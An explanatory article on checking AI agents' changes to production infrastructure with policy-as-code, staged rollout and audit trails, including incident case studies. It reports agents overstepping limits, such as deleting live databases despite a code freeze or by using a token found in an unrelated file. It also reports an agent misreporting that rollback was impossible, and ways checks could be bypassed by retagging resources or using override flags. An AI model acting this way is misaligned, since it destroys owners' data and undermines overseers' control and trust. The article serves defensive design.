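# Checking autonomous changes to production infrastructure with policy-as-code, digital twins and audit trails

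## What does it mean to check an autonomous change before it reaches a live system?

An autonomous change is one that software proposes to make to a running system, and checking it means testing it both before and while it takes effect. The software is often an agent, a program that chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface. The agents discussed here usually have a language model at their core. The running system is called production, and it consists of the live machines, databases and networks that real users or physical processes depend on. For example, a shop's live checkout page is in production, but the copy on a developer's laptop is not.

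Companies controlled changes to production long before agents existed, mostly with forms, reviews and committees. Newer techniques take over part of that work. Machine-readable rules determine whether a change may go ahead, a model of the live system estimates the change's effects, staged execution limits the damage if the estimate is wrong, and a lasting record shows who did what.

### Infrastructure as code and the plan

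An engineer can create a server by hand on a cloud provider's website. Many teams instead write a file describing the servers, networks, databases and permissions that should exist, and a tool creates them from that description. This practice is called infrastructure as code. Because the description is text, a change to production can start as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues can read and comment on before anyone merges them into the main copy.

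Terraform, which HashiCorp released in 2014, is a widely used tool of this kind. Its files describe the desired state of the system, and the tool works out the steps to reach it. The actual state is what is running. The two differ when somebody has edited a file but not yet applied it, or when somebody has changed a live setting by hand (engineers call this drift). *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, defines the gap as a distance, Δ = d(desired, actual). Depending on the system, d might count broken requirements or measure how much two configurations differ. Bilal and colleagues argue that good operations work shrinks Δ safely, and that this sometimes means leaving Δ alone because nobody knows enough to act.

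Terraform brings resources into line with the configuration files in two steps, plan and apply. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that the plan step reads the current state of existing resources, compares it with the files, and proposes actions to remove any differences. If the files specify three servers and two are running, the plan lists one server to create. Production doesn't change until the apply step, which carries out the actions through the cloud provider's interface. The plan makes checking practical because it lists everything the change would create, alter or delete, in a form that other programs can process.

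A plan can go out of date, though. If someone else changes the system after Terraform has computed the plan, the same edit may have a different effect. Engineers can save a plan to a file and apply it later. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, this carries out exactly the actions they approved, even if the configuration files or the real system have changed since. Those actions may still affect the changed system differently from how the engineers expected.

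By default, Terraform's apply step shows the plan and waits for a person to confirm it. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* describes two ways to bypass that prompt. The user can set an option that skips confirmation, even for deletions, or pass in a saved plan, which Terraform treats as approval. Automated systems commonly work in one of these ways, so an organisation that wants a person to agree to a deletion has to build that step itself, somewhere before the apply step.

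### How people have controlled changes

The traditional process is slow and has many stages. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, describes the usual order for computer networks. Someone files a change request stating its purpose. This is followed by an impact assessment, which estimates what else the change might affect, and then a test plan. A Change Advisory Board, a committee that authorises and schedules changes, reviews these documents and gives a first approval. Engineers then build, test and revise the change. The board meets again to review the results before the change goes to production.

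Software teams also use peer review, in which a colleague reads the edits before they go any further. They may then try the change in a staging environment, a separate installation that resembles production but has no customers on it. Rollout can also be gradual. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires every non-emergency rollout to proceed in stages, each on a small fraction of traffic and capacity. If something goes wrong, the team rolls the change back, returning the system to its earlier state.

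Government standards follow much the same sequence. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's control for configuration changes. Under this control, organisations review each proposed change with its security and privacy impact in mind, approve or disapprove it, document the decision, implement the approved changes and keep the records.

The best figures on how well these checks work come from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which examined over a million production changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. *Implementing Technology Change* (FCA, 2021) reports that 1.6% of the changes led to an incident. For changes that firms classed as major, the figure was 3.8%, even though major changes generally get more scrutiny. The advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw, and some rejected none all year. The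 FCA suspected that many boards were coordinating changes more than checking them.

That may be right, but the numbers do not prove it. Nobody knows how the same major changes would have gone without a board, and the prospect of a board meeting may have stopped weak proposals before they reached it. Participants in the FCA's workshops attributed the higher incident rate to complexity and to the difficulty of breaking major changes into smaller pieces. The finding most clearly relevant to automation is that firms relied heavily on manual testing and peer review, both of which depend on people having time to read.

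### What alters when an agent proposes the change

Agents take up the time reviewers have for reading changes. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 GitHub pull requests that touched infrastructure code between January 2025 and May 2026. Agents accounted for fewer than 100 a month before May 2025, but for 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total. Their requests are also longer. The median human request changed 71 lines, compared with 247 for requests that openly credited an agent and 302 for those where only traces in the edit history showed that an agent was involved. Requests with hidden agents outnumbered the openly credited ones by 2.6 to 1, so a reviewer often cannot tell from the name on a request whether a person or an agent wrote it.

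These are proposals, and Barrak and colleagues did not track how many reached a live system. They also did not find that agents write worse configurations across the board. In 2,645 matched pairs, 10.4% of agent requests and 10.3% of human ones introduced a pattern associated with wasted resources or poor upkeep, such as putting too many resources in a single file. That comparison did not cover safety, but other counts in the study are more closely related to it. Of the agent requests that extended existing infrastructure, 24.1% also broadened permissions. A more tentative count suggests that roughly a quarter of agent migrations and removals might have destroyed a resource that holds data. Some of these changes were surely intended, but a reviewer still has to work out which ones.

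*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how this load affects reviewers. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output of merged pull requests with AI. After ten months, their output had nearly doubled. Each reviewer had about twice as many requests, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not collapse. But the study covered software in general, where a bad edit is often easy to undo. If an infrastructure change deletes a database, reverting the text file behind the change does not restore the data.

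Speed is a separate problem from volume. If a change must pass two board meetings, people have days to notice a mistake. An agent with permission to apply its own plan can leave them only seconds, in which case a safeguard that depends on someone happening to look will come too late.

An agent may also understand a system less well than an engineer who has run it for years and knows things that no document contains. The agent works from what its tools return, and Bilal and colleagues list several reasons that this can be unreliable: operating manuals lag behind the systems they describe, monitoring covers only part of the traffic, and tickets are ambiguous. They also describe "narrative drift", in which the agent produces a coherent explanation that is only loosely tied to the system in front of it. People misread dashboards too, but a language model's wrong explanation may read just as well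 as a right one, so a reviewer can infer very little from the quality of the prose.

A person at the end of the process does not guarantee that anyone verifies the work. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording what coding agents do, reports that about one in four code-changing episodes in its data ended unverified, although every episode had a human at the end.

### The order of the checks

An organisation that wants to let agents propose changes can arrange the checks as a pipeline:

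1. **Proposal.** The agent submits a plan, its reasons and a way to undo the change. Production stays as it was.
2. **Rule check.** Is the change allowed? The organisation has written its operating rules in a form that a program can evaluate, which is policy-as-code. The program, a policy engine, compares the plan with the rules and returns a decision such as allow, deny or escalate to a person.
3. **Twin test.** What would the change do? Engineers or the agent try it on a digital twin, a model or working copy of the live system that its operators keep up to date with data from the original. The answer is only as good as the twin's fidelity, meaning how closely its behaviour matches the real system's for the question at hand.
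4. **Approval.** Who accepts the risk? Someone with the authority to do so looks at the results so far and says yes or no. For minor changes the yes may be a standing one, which a person gave in advance for a whole class of actions.
5. **Staged execution.** The change goes to a small part of production first, and spreads only if the measurements stay good. Otherwise the system rolls back.
6. **Record.** What happened? The audit trail holds what the agent proposed, what the rules and the approver decided, what ran, and on what evidence. It comes last in the list, but the recording has to start with the proposal.

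Rules come first because evaluating them usually takes little time and computing power. Running a twin takes more, and an experienced engineer's attention is scarcer still. Checking in this order stops forbidden changes before anyone spends much time on them. It also gives the approver the earlier results, which they need to judge the change.

A gate is a point between steps that a change cannot pass until a stated check has succeeded. Bilal and colleagues define it as a function g(a, E, Π, I) that returns either allow or deny. The proposed action is *a*, the evidence *E* is every tool call the agent made together with its output, and Π is the organisation's policy. *I* is the set of invariants, properties that must hold in every state, not just on average, such as "no two customers share an account number". The agent's own confidence is not an input. A gate also needs an enforcement point,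 a component that intercepts the action and carries out the decision. The gate protects production only if every route to production passes through that point.

Bilal and colleagues propose giving the approver a fixed bundle of information instead of a transcript of the agent's conversation. The bundle contains the exact difference the change would make, the conditions the change assumes, the completed checks, the staged rollout plan, the rollback triggers, and pointers to the evidence.

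Designers disagree about when a person has to be involved. *Aether* leaves deployment decisions to a human operator. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that at least one person other than the author sign off every pull request that touches an infrastructure directory. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) instead sorts actions by risk. An agent may retry a failed task without asking, medium-risk actions need one approval, and anything that touches data deletion always needs a human. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) similarly separates low-risk trial rollouts from database migrations, which go to a person. A blanket rule is simpler and harder to get around, but given what He and colleagues saw, it risks producing many approvals that nobody thought about. Sorting by risk saves attention for the changes that need it, if the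 sorting is right.

Most of the evidence for this pipeline concerns its individual parts. Bilal and colleagues, whose search ran to August 2026, found 13 language-model systems that researchers had evaluated on operational work. Eight only read data and offered diagnoses. The other five could propose changes or carry out limited ones. None of the 13 had been evaluated on the full chain from proposal through independent verification and execution to rollback.

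### The running example

The following case is invented. An online shop keeps its data in a database, and the shop's operators tell an agent to cut the database's costs. The agent proposes a change with three edits:

- **(a)** Open port 5432 to the whole internet so that a reporting tool can connect. A port is a numbered entry point on a networked machine, and 5432 is the usual one for PostgreSQL, a common database program.
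- **(b)** Lower the connection limit from 500 to 300. The limit caps how many connections to the database can be open at the same time.
- **(c)** Delete a database replica that has had no queries for 21 days. A replica is a further copy of the database, which the database software keeps in step with the main one.

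## Why are instructions and access permissions not enough?

Protections such as instructions and access limits did not prevent an agent from damaging a live system in four incidents between July 2025 and July 2026. Each time, the agent held valid credentials and the system accepted its requests as legitimate. The shop's operators would be relying on the same kind of protection if they skipped most of that pipeline and instead told the agent never to delete anything important and gave it a login that reaches only what the job needs.

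### Kiro and the Cost Explorer interruption

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses in-house. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which means removing the running installation and building it again. AWS treated such tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but here the engineers could proceed without it.

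Amazon rejects this account. The company blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Amazon now requires peer review for production access.

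The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon also told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so both sides agree that the permissions were too wide. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The two sides mainly dispute whether the agent's choice of action counts as a cause. Both the permissions and the agent's choice seem to be causes. The deletion would have failed without the role, and nobody would have used the role that way without the agent's plan. Amazon's postmortem is internal, and neither account explains what problem the engineers had given Kiro or how they restored the service.

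The sides also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper attributed to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service" and later called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false".

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit's customers build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business SaaStr, was using it for what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment. A code freeze was in force, so nobody should have been changing anything. The agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). It deleted the live database anyway (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*).

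Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. The permission that mattered was therefore the database connection, which let the agent building the app reach the live version's data with no barrier between them. Replit began to roll out separate databases for development and production, and started work on a planning mode in which the agent can only chat.

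The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin announced that the rollback had worked. Someone relying on the agent's answer might have given up on data that still existed.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. In April 2026 it was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this it looked for an API token, which programs use like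 a password, and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database, which was gone nine seconds later.

The credential the agent found was a Railway API token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove custom web domains. Crane and Abdelwahab, whose *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* is Railway's own account of the incident, both describe this token and print the same command, addressed to Railway's API. Abdelwahab adds that the token was account-scoped, the broadest type, with access to everything in the account. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, mistakenly describes it as an AWS key.

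Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Those types differ in how much of an account they can reach, however, and Abdelwahab mentions none that could edit domains but not delete storage. A project token that covered production might therefore have allowed the same call.

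Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours so that a person who clicked the wrong button could undo the mistake, but its programming interface lacked this check and deleted data immediately. PocketOS initially had only a three-month-old backup to restore from, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway now delays deletions through the programming interface by 48 hours too.

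### A live database in place of a disposable one

Claude Opus 5 wiped the database of a personal website on 28 July 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, 2026). The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages, according to a Russian report on the case, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it read the code, run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

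One of those commands was `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma is a tool for managing database structure, and this command compares two versions of a structure. It can do this by replaying the project's past changes in a scratch copy called a shadow database. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, because a shadow database is supposed to be disposable. The agent had entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

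According to Antipov's headline, the model mistook production for a test environment. That may be right, or the model may have misunderstood what the setting does. Either way, the command would have looked harmless to a reviewer scanning for words like "delete" or "drop".

The developer's database access allowed all of this, and nothing checked whether the "disposable" database was disposable. Prisma's documentation warns that using the same address for the main and shadow databases might delete all the data. A program that compared the two addresses might have caught the mistake. Backups restored part of the content, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from other sources.

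### An authorised action and a safe one

An action is authorised if its credential permits that operation on that resource, which a permission system can look up. The action is safe if its results, given the system's present state, are acceptable to the owner. A permission system usually lacks the information to judge this, such as whether a business depends on a storage volume or whether another copy of the data exists. In Abdelwahab's description of Railway's interface, a program authenticates and calls an operation, and the operation runs.

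Even people who track incidents blur the distinction between unwanted results and unauthorized actions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, and its *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized". Nobody at Amazon seems to have wanted the interruption, but according to both accounts, the permissions allowed what Kiro did.

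Narrower permissions would have helped in several of these cases. Separate databases would have kept Replit's agent away from the live data, and a read-only login would have protected the website. But the website's developer wanted the agent to repair the database's structure, and a login that can restructure tables can usually drop them too. Permission to delete storage volumes covers both an abandoned test volume and one the company depends on. Tight permissions prevent many accidents, but the rest come from permissions the task requires. To prevent those, a person or an automated system has to check the specific change.

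### Why a prompt is advice

A language model's output depends on all the text it receives as input, including its instructions, the files it has opened, the results of earlier commands and any error messages. An instruction makes some outputs less likely without ruling them out, and unless someone has built a separate check, nothing compares the output with the instruction before a tool acts on it. By contrast, if an access token does not permit deleting volumes, a request to delete one fails regardless of what the model has written.

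The PocketOS agent had a rule, as Crane quotes it, never to run irreversible commands in the version-control program git unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume through Railway's interface is not a git command. Most engineers would see that the rule's purpose covers the deletion anyway, but whether an agent applies it that broadly depends on the model, and the person who wrote the rule cannot guarantee it. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing."

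Crane knows the wording because the agent, when asked afterwards, listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, and Replit's agent likewise wrote that it had "panicked". I would not rely on either text as evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The PocketOS text does suggest that the rule was in the model's input, but it did not prevent the deletion.

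An agent's instructions also compete with other text it reads. Madden notes that when a database tool blocks a risky command, the error message often includes the option that overrides the block, such as one for accepting data loss. An agent trying to finish a task can then see how to bypass the safeguard. Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma without a reset command or a shadow database, so this diagnosis suits the company, but the error messages do exist.

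A setting in the agent's software protects better than an instruction in a prompt, because the software can pause before it runs a command. Amazon says that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before any action. But users can configure which actions it may take, so they can weaken this protection.

An instruction to ask first still prevents many accidents if the agent nearly always follows it. But it is a poor last safeguard against a deletion that nobody can undo, because a single lapse is enough to cause one.

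### Could any tool or manual action have done the same?

Amazon's reply is right about what is possible. Any person or agent with a role that allows deletion can delete things, and people do make the same mistakes. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's help forum, a user reports running the same Prisma command with the same error and losing every table in a production database. The user writes "I ran", though an agent may have suggested the command. Ordinary automation can do even more damage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that hit services such as Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

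It is unclear whether agents are more likely than people to make such a mistake. Abdelwahab argues that a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent acts on an interpretation of its task, which can drift. The PocketOS incident fits that description, since an engineer with a login problem in staging would probably not have searched unrelated files for another credential and then deleted a storage volume. But Abdelwahab offers no figures, and Railway has an interest in stressing the agent's part because its own interface ran the deletion without a delay. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures either.

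Agents can also miss safeguards that people would encounter. Someone deleting the PocketOS volume by hand would probably have used Railway's website and had 48 hours to undo the deletion. At AWS, if the Financial Times is right, a colleague would normally have had to approve the change. Even if Amazon is right that any tool could have caused the interruption, that is a reason to require changes by both people and agents to pass the same enforcement point.

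Human and machine contributions are often hard to separate. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev made a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify which resources were real. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then erased the live site and years of course data. AWS support helped with the recovery. Grigorev later wrote that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

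### What incident collections can show about frequency

Collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor can show that a kind of failure happens, and often how it happens. Its rate per change cannot be calculated from them, because that requires a count of all changes, including successful ones. The FCA had such a count for the firms it examined, but the collections have no equivalent count for changes made by agents.

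The missing count of agents' changes is probably growing quickly. Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reported in December that agents create 60% of new databases at Supabase, the company that hosted the database in the July case. If agents make twice as many changes and the risk per change stays the same, incidents also double. A rising number of entries is therefore weak evidence that agents are becoming less reliable.

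The number of recorded incidents depends partly on which ones become public. The July case did because the developer posted about it on Reddit, but a company that quietly restores its data from a backup may never appear. Companies also influence which cases count as AI incidents. Nolan describes an internal Amazon document about outages in early 2026 that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to CNBC, that reference was removed before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

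Individual entries can be wrong or out of date. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which is labelled "AI generated", reports permanent data loss, though the rollback worked. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss and does not reflect Railway's later data recovery. A case with many reports may still lack independent confirmation. One report filed under the Kiro incident, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), is a personal blog post based on press coverage. One of the three reports filed under Incident 1676 dates the July event to early August.

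Collections of AI incidents also leave out the same mistakes when people make them without AI, so they can't be used to tell whether agents are worse than people. Hosting companies might be able to make that comparison from their own logs, if the logs show who or what sent each request. Railway's interface processed the PocketOS agent's request just as it would have processed one from an ordinary script.

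## How do machine-readable rules decide on a proposed change?

A policy engine decides on a proposed change by checking it against written rules, which can be more specific than access permissions. For example, a rule can block the deletion of a storage volume with a production label, even if the agent's login permits deleting volumes.

### The engine and the enforcement point

The engine only returns a decision, which the enforcement point carries out. For instance, a deployment pipeline acting as the enforcement point sends the engine a plan, receives "deny" and stops. If someone has configured the pipeline to continue after a denial, the change goes ahead even though the engine correctly rejected it.

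The terms "policy enforcement point" and "policy decision point" come from XACML, an XML-based standard for access rules that the standards body OASIS first ratified in 2003. The enforcement point intercepts a request, and the separate decision point evaluates it. The decision point can return four answers: permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate. Indeterminate means that the decision point could not work out whether a rule's conditions held.

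According to Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy*, the main reason to separate rules from the software they govern is that the people responsible for the rules can read, change and distribute them without rebuilding the software. If several pipelines take their rules from the same place, a security team can tighten a rule for all of them at once.

### From plan to decision

Open Policy Agent, or OPA, is an open-source policy engine, and Rego is the language for its rules. Open Policy Agent's tutorial for Terraform has four steps:

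1. An engineer or a pipeline runs Terraform's plan step and saves the result to a file.
2. A second Terraform command converts the file to JSON, a text format of named values that most programs can read.
3. OPA loads the JSON and the rules, and evaluates the rule that the user has asked about.
4. OPA returns the rule's value, which may be true or false, a number, or a list of messages giving reasons.

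The tutorial's policy scores the size of a change. Creating a server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. Creating an autoscaling group, a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, adds 10 points and deleting one adds 100. OPA authorises a plan if it scores below 30 and does not change access permissions. A plan that creates one server and one group scores 11 and passes, while a plan that creates one server and three groups scores 31 and fails.

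The score covers only those two resource types, though, so a plan that only deleted a production database would score 0 and pass. That is acceptable in a teaching example, but any policy designed this way scores changes to unlisted resource types as harmless.

### A rule that rejects edit (a)

Suppose the shop runs its database on AWS and describes it in Terraform. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains that each entry under `resource_changes` gives a resource's address and type, the actions Terraform will take, and the resource's values before and after. Without the fields that don't matter here, the agent's plan looks like this:

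```json
{
  "resource_changes": [
    {
      "address": "aws_security_group.shop_db",
      "type": "aws_security_group",
      "change": {
        "actions": ["update"],
        "after": {
          "ingress": [
            {"from_port": 5432, "to_port": 5432,
             "cidr_blocks": ["0.0.0.0/0"]}
          ]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "address": "aws_db_parameter_group.shop_db",
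      "type": "aws_db_parameter_group",
      "change": {
        "actions": ["update"],
        "after": {
          "parameter": [{"name": "max_connections", "value": "300"}]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "address": "aws_db_instance.replica",
      "type": "aws_db_instance",
      "change": {"actions": ["delete"], "after": null}
    }
  ]
}
```

The three entries are edits (a), (b) and (c) in order. A security group is AWS's list of who may connect to a resource and on which ports. The range `0.0.0.0/0` stands for every address in the older and still common numbering system, IPv4. This Rego rule rejects the opening:

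```rego
package shop.database

deny contains msg if {
    some res in input.resource_changes
    res.type == "aws_security_group"
    some opening in res.change.after.ingress
    "0.0.0.0/0" in opening.cidr_blocks
    opening.from_port <= 5432
    opening.to_port >= 5432
    msg := $"{res.address} opens port 5432 to the whole internet"
}
```

Here `deny` is a set of messages, and OPA adds one whenever every line between the braces holds. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* describes the lines as joined by AND. If a team writes several rules named `deny`, OPA combines their messages, so a message from any one of them is enough to deny the change.

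The first line inside the braces makes OPA try the others on each entry in the plan.

- **Security group.** The type matches, and the entry has one opening, whose address list contains `0.0.0.0/0`. The port range starts no higher than 5432 and ends no lower, so every line holds and OPA adds the message.
- **Parameter group.** This resource holds the database's settings. Its type is different, so the second line fails and OPA adds nothing.
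- **Replica.** The second line fails here too.

OPA returns a list with one item:

```json
["aws_security_group.shop_db opens port 5432 to the whole internet"]
```

HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, can run rules like this one and treats an empty list as a pass (HashiCorp, *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*). This list isn't empty, so the plan fails. All three edits fail because the apply step would have carried them out together. The message identifies the resource to fix, and the agent has to submit a new plan without edit (a).

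The rule can let through a change that allows all traffic, because Terraform files often express "all traffic" as protocol -1 with a port range of 0 to 0, which doesn't include 5432. It also doesn't check the separate field for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses.

A missing value can stop a Rego rule from producing a message, because an expression that refers to the value is undefined and an undefined line stops the rule. Open Policy Agent's language guide gives the example of a `deny` rule that checks a user's location and puts the username in its message. If the username is missing, the rule returns nothing, even though the check doesn't use it. The guide recommends the newer `$"..."` form of text used above, which prints a placeholder instead. HCP Terraform treats an empty result as a pass, so a rule that failed in this way has the same result as a rule that found no fault. XACML's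 "indeterminate" answer distinguishes the two cases.

Terraform also leaves some values out of the plan because they won't exist until the apply step, and marks them in a separate field, `after_unknown`. If edit (a) took its address range from a resource that Terraform had not yet created, the rule would not find `0.0.0.0/0` and would not flag the edit. A second rule could reject any security group whose address ranges are still unknown.

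Some other examples, including HashiCorp's, begin rules with `deny[msg]`, which is older syntax. OPA 1.0 came out in December 2024, and its syntax changes broke existing rules, according to env0, which sells infrastructure software.

### Why edits (b) and (c) pass

A new plan with only edits (b) and (c) produces an empty list, since neither changes a security group. The plan passes, which means only that it violates none of the rules.

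The shop could write a rule about connection limits, but somebody would have to choose the number. A limit of 300 is fine if the shop never needs more than 300 connections at once. The plan contains the limits but not the number of connections the shop uses.

Edit (c) is easier to catch. A rule can search each entry's actions for "delete", which also finds replacements, because Terraform lists those as a deletion plus a creation. The shop could then send every deletion of a database resource to a person for review. That person would still have to find out whether the shop needs this replica, because the plan doesn't include even the agent's evidence that the replica went 21 days without queries.

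### Rules that use context

HCP Terraform supplies some of the missing information by combining the plan with facts about the run, such as who started it, whether it destroys everything, and what tags (short labels) the workspace has. One of HashiCorp's example rules rejects any run in a workspace that applies successful plans automatically, which restores the human confirmation that automation often skips. HashiCorp also suggests a rule against new deployments on Fridays, to reduce incidents outside working hours.

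OPA can get outside data in three ways. The caller can include it with the request, someone can load it into OPA beforehand, or the rule can fetch it from another service during evaluation. With the second method, the shop could load its highest recorded number of connections and reject any limit below it, though next month's use may exceed that number. Preloaded data can also go stale. Fetching data live avoids that, but the decision then depends on another service being available, and anyone reviewing the decision later needs to know what that service returned.

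An agent that can edit a resource's tags could bypass a rule that relies on them. Suppose a rule is lenient towards resources with the tag `environment = test`. An agent could change a production database's tag to `test`, perhaps while tidying labels, in the same plan that removes another of the database's protections. The rule would be harder to bypass if it took the environment from the tag's "before" value, or from workspace settings that the agent cannot change.

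### Default deny, warnings and escalation

The shop's rule allows everything it does not name, whereas under default deny the engine refuses a change unless some rule permits it. The OPA tutorial does this by setting authorisation to false and making it true only when the score and permission checks succeed. Default deny protects against changes that nobody foresaw if the conditions for permission are strict enough, which the tutorial's are not for databases. It also blocks legitimate work until someone writes a rule for it, so it is more practical for an agent with ten tools than for plans that may contain hundreds of resource types.

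A rule can also warn without blocking. In Styra's policy product for OPA, "enforce" and "deny" rules reject a Terraform change, while "monitor" and "warn" rules only report it. Warnings suit a new rule that may contain mistakes. They do little to restrain an agent that applies its own plans, unless a person or program reads the warnings before the apply step.

OPA can return any structured data, so a rule can escalate a change to a person instead of allowing or denying it. An escalated change waits until that person decides. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes an engine with these three outcomes for software releases. In its example, an agent requests the rollback of a canary, the small part of production that gets a new version first. The engine allows the rollback if the agent reports a confidence above 0.8. Otherwise, it requires approval or denies the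 request.

Using an agent's confidence to decide on a change is questionable, because an agent that has misread the system may still be very confident. The gate that Bilal and colleagues define leaves confidence out. A confidence threshold carries little risk for rolling back a canary, since a needless rollback does little harm, but the same threshold would be a poor test for deleting a database.

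Baqar and colleagues also give agents more freedom as their record improves. At the final stage, an agent has full freedom to act, under continuous audit and with a kill switch. To reach it, the agent needs a 95% success rate and no policy violations over 100 deployments. An agent that broke a rule in 3% of deployments would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 without a violation, so a clean record offers limited assurance. The reported improvements come partly from simulated data, so they give little guidance on whether the thresholds are right.

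### Where a rule can be enforced

The same rule can apply at several points between the agent's first edit and the live system. One is the admission check in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes can run this check on each request to create, change or delete something in the cluster before accepting it.

| Enforcement point | What the check can read | What it cannot read | Routes round it |
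|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | The edited files and who submitted them | The live state, and the actions Terraform will derive from it | Applying from a laptop, or changing a live setting by hand |
| Plan | Each creation, update and deletion, with old and new values | Values that Terraform learns only at the apply step, and effects on users | Commands and requests that do not go through Terraform |
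| Kubernetes admission | The requested object and who asked for it | The rest of the change, and resources outside the cluster | Direct requests to the cloud provider or a database |
| Gateway in front of an agent's tools | The tool, its inputs and the user's identity | What the tool does with the inputs | Any tool or credential that works without the gateway |
| Cloud provider's interface | Each request to the provider, whoever sends it | The purpose of the request and the steps still to come | Direct connections to a database, and other providers |

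Checks near the top of the table return a result early, when an agent can correct a mistake with almost no effort. Checks near the bottom are harder to avoid but use less information about the change as a whole. An organisation that uses only one check therefore gives up either early warning or coverage.

The incidents in the previous section show that a rule can only stop changes that reach it. The PocketOS agent's deletion request would never have reached a rule on pull requests or Terraform plans, but it would have reached a check inside Railway's interface. In the July 2026 case, even a check at the hosting company's management interface would probably have missed the deletion, because the command to drop a table goes to the database, not to the hosting company.

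It also matters who can switch the check off. Terrakube's *Policy Governance (OPA)* describes a Terraform service that evaluates rules on the plan inside its own runner, where developers cannot remove them by editing their code. Xenit's *Blast Radius* describes a size limit, 50 by default, that a person running the plan locally can override with a setting. This helps an engineer planning a large change, but an agent with access to the same command line can also use the override, so the limit has to apply again somewhere the agent cannot reach.

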